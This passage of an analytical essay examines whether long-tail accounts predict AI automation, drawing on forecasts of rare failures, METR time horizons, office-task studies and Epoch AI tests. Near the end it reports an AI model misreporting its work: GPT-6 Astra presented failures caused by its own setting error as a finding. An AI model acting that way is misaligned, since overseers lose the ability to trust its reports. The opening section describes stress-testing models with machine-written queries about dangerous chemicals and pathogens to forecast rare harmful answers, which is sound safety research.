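1 − Π(1 − p_i)

where p_i is the probability for query i. Jones and colleagues found that this overall risk could be high even when no single query was likely to get a bad answer. Failures can therefore be rare without coming from rare queries. A chatbot could give a safe answer to a common question 999,999 times and a dangerous one the next time, and developers wouldn't prevent this by collecting stranger questions.

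The main experiments used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results on much larger sets. For the worst query, forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 50 (an average error of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). A simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries was wrong by a factor of about 250.

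Although the average error was a factor of 50, Jones and colleagues report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The method underestimated the risk only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

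The forecasts were more accurate when the probabilities were larger. In a smaller experiment with repeated answers, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In some cases, no test query produced harmful instructions more than half the time, but a query in the larger set did. The method predicted 75% of these cases.

These forecasts depend on the test queries coming from the same distribution as the queries in use, but real attackers change their approach when one fails. The forecasts also depend on the ten highest scores being far enough into the tail for the line to be straight, and another set of test queries can give a noticeably different line. Because developers have to choose a behaviour before they can forecast it, the method can't reveal a kind of failure they haven't thought to look for.

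The largest sets had 500,000 queries, but Jones and colleagues write that deployed models handle billions a day. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line by a factor of a million, while their experiments extended it by a factor of 1,000 at most, so they seem optimistic in thinking that going further would require only slightly more extrapolation. The errors did not grow much between 10,000 and 90,000 queries, which is encouraging, but the line could still bend beyond that range.

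But the reason to worry about rare failures doesn't depend on the line. Suppose a chatbot gives a seriously harmful answer to one query in 10 million. A test of 3,000 queries would find no such answers 99.97% of the time. In a billion queries, we would expect about 100 harmful answers, and the chance of none would be practically zero. The developer would need to test about 30 million queries to have a 95% chance of seeing even one.

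## Whether the label predicts what AI can do

When people use the label "heavy-tailed" to forecast what AI will do, they usually conclude that AI will not do the job soon. They rely on three premises from the standard explanation of why driving took so long to automate: the job has a long tail of rare case types, AI systems fail on those cases, and the job requires the system to handle them without a person's help.

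People who dispute the conclusion often dispute different premises. The commenter who replied to Wentworth rejected the first premise, saying that possible failures can be numerous without being likely. People reject the second if they think AI systems can handle an unfamiliar case by combining familiar parts, as networks did with images of rare digits. Casado and Wang reject the third for chatbots, because users can correct a bad answer. Robotaxi companies reject it in practice whenever a remote assistant helps one of their cars.

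Even if all three premises are true today, the conclusion follows only if AI systems will also keep failing on rare case types for some stated time. People who extrapolate from recent progress reject this further premise. The missing-mass calculations give a rate of improvement, but only for a system that learns one case type at a time.

The premises also have to be about the same rare cases. Suppose a hotel wants an AI system to answer its telephone. Unusual subjects account for 30% of calls, the system fails when callers speak unusual languages, and the hotel must not mishandle a call about a fire. These facts seem to fit the three premises, but they don't show that the hotel needs a person. The system may handle calls about fires well, and the hotel may be willing to lose a few callers who speak unusual languages.

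### Labels given in advance

The most common objection to the label is that people apply it after AI has failed. Koopman's definition makes this easy to do, because almost any mistake a car makes qualifies as an edge case.

The best defence of the label as a predictor is that Koopman applied it more than two years before Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix. But his hypothesis had no date or number that could turn out wrong, and in 2020 Casado and Bornstein put driving and chatbots in roughly the opposite order.

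Even if the label correctly predicted the order of those two jobs, that would be weak evidence, since labels assigned at random would match the order half the time. A test on ten jobs, five of them labelled heavy-tailed, could give much stronger evidence. There are 252 ways to choose five jobs out of ten, so random labels would match exactly the five that AI takes on last only 0.4% of the time.

To run this test, a defender would need people who don't know how well AI is doing at the jobs to label them from records of cases. The records could supply the share of cases outside the 100 most common types, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, and the average loss from a failure. The defender would also have to decide beforehand what counts as AI having taken on a job.

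*Long Tails and the Impact of GPT on Labor* (Kausik, March 2023) came closer to this than most. It proposes predicting job losses from how much of an occupation's tail of rare tasks a technology covers. If the technology covers only the common tasks, workers have more time for rare ones and become more productive. If it covers much of the tail, wages may fall or workers may lose their jobs.

Kausik illustrates this with a worker who can do 80% of the tasks in an occupation, which is enough to meet nearly all the needs of about half the customers. Software then takes over the most common 30% of tasks. This gives the worker time to learn more of the rare ones, and the worker and software together satisfy 80% of customers. Since the software could satisfy only 2% alone, Kausik credits the worker with the other 78%, which is 56% more than before. If the software could satisfy 20% alone, the worker's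 contribution would be at most 80%, barely more than 78%, and better software would start to reduce it. The curve behind these figures comes from a study of people's tastes in things such as films and music, so the numbers don't describe any real occupation.

The paper also gives two historical cases. Accounting software took over common tasks, yet the number of accountants in the United States grew by about 35% between 2000 and 2022, and their real wages rose. In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated a 98% probability that machines would take over accounting jobs. A forecaster using Kausik's test at the time might have done better, although Kausik chose the example after the outcome was known.

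The other case is telephone switchboard operators. Automatic exchanges first handled local calls, then long-distance and finally international ones, until no operators were needed. This fits Kausik's rule, but it is a problem for the claim that a long tail delays automation, because telephone calls have a huge number of rare destinations, and telephone numbers made the rarest as easy to reach as the most common.

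Kausik then tested the chatbots of 2023. ChatGPT gave a correct biography of Barack Obama but made several mistakes about Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google executive. It also recited pi correctly to 15 digits, but when asked for six of those digits individually, it got three wrong. It missed the seventh digit but got the ninth right. ChatGPT had just printed all of these digits, so the rarity of the facts can't explain its mistakes on them.

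Kausik concluded that, "absent breakthroughs", such systems would make people more productive without displacing them on a mass scale. The exception for breakthroughs makes this forecast hard to prove wrong. The test also went out of date almost at once. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had a search engine, already got the biographies and the digits of pi right, and failed only when Kausik asked for the digits of pi divided by three. A forecaster would have to repeat the test on every new model, and would learn more about the models than about the occupations.

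### The job's tail and the system's tail

Another objection is that the length of a tail depends on how someone divides the cases and which learner they have in mind. A defender of the distinction could answer this by choosing one reference system before counting, then repeating the count with coarser and finer groupings of cases. If jobs kept the same order from lightest-tailed to heaviest-tailed, the choice of grouping wouldn't matter much for the forecast.

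It is harder to decide whether the tail that matters is in the job or in the system's training data. Cunningham (2025), in *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs*, argues that it is in the training data. On this account, language models have seen far more examples than any person but extrapolate from them less well, so they do well on common problems and badly on rare ones.

Cunningham predicts that software engineers who use Python, a very popular language, will use ChatGPT a lot, while engineers who work with a company's proprietary software will use it little. Both groups keep facing new problems, but only the Python engineers' problems resemble ones on the internet. The two jobs could have equally long tails, and a forecaster who looked only at the jobs would miss the difference in ChatGPT use.

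Cunningham's formal model makes the idea of similarity exact. A question q is a list of p features, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is a weighted sum of them. The learner doesn't know the weights and has to infer them from questions whose answers it has seen. Its expected squared error on a new question is

σ²‖(I − P)q‖²

Here σ² is the variance of each weight before the learner has seen anything, and (I − P)q is the part of the question that no combination of earlier questions can reproduce.

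Suppose the features are whether a flat has a balcony, a lift and a garden, and the answer is how far its rent is above or below average. The learner has seen two flats, both with a balcony and a lift, but only one with a garden. It can work out exactly the rent of a flat that has a garden but neither a balcony nor a lift. For a flat with a balcony and a garden but no lift, the error is 2σ², because the learner can't tell how much of the rent comes from the balcony and how much from the lift. A learner that has seen no flats would have an error of 3σ².

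Both flats are new to the learner, and the formula doesn't include how often they come up. If Cunningham is right, how often a case comes up in the job matters only as a clue to what the training data contain.

A defender of the label can reply that it is often a very good clue to what AI can do. For example, a self-driving company has little data on overturned trailers because they are rare on roads. The clue is weaker for chatbots, which learn largely from text that people wrote for other purposes, so there may be thousands of pages about a question that no user has ever asked.

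To settle the matter, a defender of the label would have to count how often each type of case comes up in use and how many training examples it has, then check which count predicts failure when one is high and the other is low. Trivia experiments by Kandpal and colleagues suggest that it is the number of training examples. When they removed relevant documents from the training data, the model got worse at the same questions.

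Appeals to similarity can also become circular, if every failure counts as proof that a case was unlike the training data. Cunningham's forecasts about occupations avoid this, because anyone can check whether a technology has public documentation. Later results count against some of the note's other claims. It lists as an implication that language models can't exceed human abilities, but in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. It also lists games as an area where most people beat language models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that by October 2026 the best models were winning over 90% of runs at the base difficulty of Slay the Spire, a strategy game that the best models had struggled to beat six months earlier.

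Rapid improvement is also a problem for the tail account. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, to a standard that a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result rose from 2.5% of projects when the index came out to 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, though the projects did not become less varied. Some of the gain may have come from better software around the models.

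A defender of the label could say that it predicts the order in which AI will master the types, with the rarest last, but not when. This would be a testable forecast if the defender ranked the types by frequency now and checked in two years which ones models had learned to handle. If new successes were as likely among the rare types as among the common ones, the forecast would be wrong.

### Gaps that users can't see

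Some writers call AI's abilities jagged, meaning that a system can do one task very well and fail at another that looks almost the same. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, shows that this can happen even if no task is rarer than any other.

In the model, tasks lie along a line. The AI system knows the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers between them. If a and b are neighbouring known points, the expected squared error at a task x between them is

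(x − a)(b − x)/(b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Its average over a gap is one sixth of the gap's length.

Gans compares the uneven performance of AI systems to a bridge with two repeating spans, one of 2 metres and one of 8. The average span is 5 metres, but people crossing the bridge spend 80% of their time on the long spans, so the span under their feet averages (0.2 × 2) + (0.8 × 8), or 6.8 metres. If the builders double the number of supports, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but people still spend 80% of their time on the longer ones. Likewise, a larger AI system can make smaller errors on average and remain just as uneven.

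If known points are scattered randomly, with an average of λ per unit of length, the average gap between them is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. The average error is therefore 1/(3λ). Users who can't see where the gaps are should use the system only if they can tolerate an average error of that size. If they could see the gaps, they could benefit from a much worse system, because they would use it only near the known points.

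In Gans's model, users are equally likely to need any task on the line, so there is no long tail, yet surprising failures still occur. Such failures are therefore weak evidence that a job has a long tail. A defender of the label would have to show that the failures come mainly from cases that are rare in the job.

Gans also argues that averages from benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, understate the errors that users will meet. Whether they do depends on how the benchmark's makers choose its tasks. If they drew tasks at random from what users do, the benchmark would include tasks in the long gaps as often as users meet them. Gans's model is more convincing as an explanation of why users find a system hard to trust than as a criticism of benchmarks.

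The label also predicts that there will be surprises, but not where. Someone could test this by asking experienced users to guess which tasks a system will fail at and comparing their guesses with the results. Such guesses may be getting harder to make. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in places, but that its unevenness no longer consists of simple errors or false statements, which makes it harder to describe.

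### How long the task takes

A forecaster can use task length without counting case types. The best-known example is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR times human experts on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its fitted success rate is 50%.

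*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives horizons of two seconds for GPT-2, about two hours for OpenAI's o3 and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Recent progress has been faster than one doubling every seven months. METR added GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which implies a doubling about every three months. METR switched to a larger set of tasks between those dates, but its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the new estimates generally lay within the old margins of error. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

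Toby Ord, a philosopher, proposed a simple explanation for the first of these results: a model has the same chance of failing during each minute of human work. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

A model with a one-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to 52 seconds, and 99.9% of the time only on tasks of up to 5 seconds. With a 12-hour horizon, the limits would be about ten minutes and one minute.

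Each further nine of reliability divides the length of task a model can complete by ten. If horizons double every seven months, a model needs about 23 months to gain a nine at any given length, which is close to Karpathy's two years per nine. So even without rare types of case, there could be a long gap between a demonstration and a product because the job has many steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it.

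The model fits some results better than others. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 32% as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. For Opus 4.6, METR initially estimated about one hour and 14.5 hours, a ratio of 7%, but it later revised those estimates.

Gus Hamilton later found that, for every model in METR's data, failure becomes less likely as a task goes on, and Ord was convinced. With Hamilton's typical curve, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about three seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better and gives a limit about 20 times as long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

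We would expect a falling failure rate if some kinds of task are much harder for a model than others. Suppose the model has a ten-minute horizon on one kind of task and a ten-hour horizon on another, and each kind makes up half of all tasks. It then succeeds on 47% of one-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, it would succeed on 22% of two-hour tasks, but it succeeds on 44% because nearly all its successes come from the kind with the ten-hour horizon.

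METR reports a similar pattern for GPT-5. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally gives a model six attempts at each task. If GPT-5's chance of success depended only on a task's length, it would have succeeded on all six attempts for at most 7% of these tasks and failed on all six for at most 5%.

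This is good evidence that a model consistently fails at some types of task, as the tail account requires. But it doesn't show that those types are rare. A defender of that account could check by asking software engineers, before any model attempts the tasks, how often each type comes up in their work.

METR warns against applying its horizons to whole jobs. Its tasks are tidy and come with clear instructions, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. The estimates also depend on which people the models are compared with. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon by comparing a model's success curve with the human one. If people with better incentives could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 by this definition would be only 36 minutes.

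### Small differences between short and long tasks

Task length matters much less in a larger study of ordinary office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had 41 language models attempt examples of 6,648 tasks from O\*NET. People with experience of the work gave over 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, where a 7 meant that a manager would accept the result without edits, as minimally sufficient.

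The models reached that standard 60% of the time. Making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. The contrast with a constant failure rate is very large:

| Time a person needs | Constant failure rate, one-hour horizon | Fitted curve for office tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 73% |
| 10 minutes | 89% | 68% |
| 100 minutes | 31% | 62% |
| 1,000 minutes | 0.001% | 55% |

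The fitted curve combines models of very different ability, so its shape is more useful than its level. Models failed on more than a quarter of tasks that take a person one minute, so something other than task length must account for most of the failures.

The result has held up as the study has grown. In a March 2026 version covering over 3,000 tasks, Mertens and colleagues described the link between length and success as "surprisingly flat". The fall was 7.6 points in that version and became slightly smaller with more data.

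Mertens and colleagues describe two ways AI could improve. In a crashing wave, models quickly go from nearly always failing at some tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, models get somewhat better at almost everything. They found a rising tide. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they expect success rates of 88–97% by 2030.

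The study wasn't designed to include a tail, so this result doesn't refute the tail account. Mertens and colleagues kept only examples that experienced workers judged realistic and representative, so they probably removed many of the odd cases. They also left out tasks for which GPT-4 estimated a time saving of less than 10%. If the study were repeated with examples drawn at random from workers' records, and success fell sharply on the odd ones, the tail account would gain a lot of support.

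A rising tide can also take a long time to reach a strict reliability threshold. In the study, failure rates halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, a failure rate of 30% in late 2025 would take about 11 to 14 years to fall to 1%. AI could then be useful for first drafts almost immediately but remain unsuitable for jobs where mistakes are dangerous until the late 2030s. Improvement may speed up, though, and the newest models in the study are already more than a year old.

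Each account needs different information beforehand, and different evidence would count against it:

| Account | What a forecaster needs to know | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Long tail | How often each case type occurs in the job | Systems fail as often on common types as on rare ones |
| Task length | How long each task takes a person | Systems fail nearly as often on short tasks as on long ones |
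| Similarity to training data | What the system has learned from | Systems fail as often on familiar cases as on unfamiliar ones |
| Unseen gaps | Where users expect the system to fail | Users can reliably name the failures beforehand |
| Rising tide | How earlier models did on the same tasks | Large jumps on a few tasks and little change elsewhere |

### Two models with the same benchmark score

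The research group Epoch AI tested six leading models in November on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, but on these tasks GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

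Each score is the share of a marking scheme that a model satisfied, so it overstates how close the model is to finishing the work. If a task had ten independent requirements, a model that met each one 65% of the time would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. At 82%, it would meet all ten 14% of the time.

AI systems failed every task partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of the previous round, explains that Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing tasks that AI can already do makes it look less able to do the job than it is.

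Neither a long tail in the work nor task length can by itself explain why the two models differed, because both models faced the same tasks. Any explanation has to include a difference between the models that the benchmarks didn't show.

Benchmarks could miss a difference in how well models handle open-ended questions. Suppose 90% of a benchmark consists of well-defined questions and 10% of open-ended ones. One model gets 88% of the well-defined questions and 58% of the open-ended ones right, while another gets 90% and 40%. Both score 85%. In a job where the proportions are reversed, the first would score 61% and the second 45%. The arithmetic would be the same with "common" and "rare" in place of "well-defined" and "open-ended", so we can't tell from the gap alone which explanation is right.

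The mistakes are more informative. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

These tasks are part of Epoch AI's regular work, so they aren't rare in the job. Every chart and experiment differs in its details, but any job looks heavy-tailed if you divide it that finely. Dissimilarity to the training data better explains the model's trouble with the chart, since few charts on the internet follow Epoch AI's style. But giving the model the examples didn't solve the problem, whereas Kandpal and colleagues found that supplying the missing information solved most of the problem with rare facts.

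Hong and colleagues think the main difference is between clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and open-ended ones that involve judgment. This distinction fits the evidence better than rarity does. It is also consistent with METR's finding that AI agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when an automatic check scores it.

Open-endedness doesn't explain everything either, because models rank differently on different tests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. The paper also describes the model as bad at software engineering, which is usually among the better-defined kinds of work.

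Epoch AI could compare the explanations directly in its next round. Before testing any models, its staff could rank the tasks by how often they do them, how long they take, how much similar work is public, and how precisely the instructions define a good result. If the models then did worst on the tasks that staff do least often, even among tasks that were equally long and equally well defined, that would confirm a prediction of the tail account.
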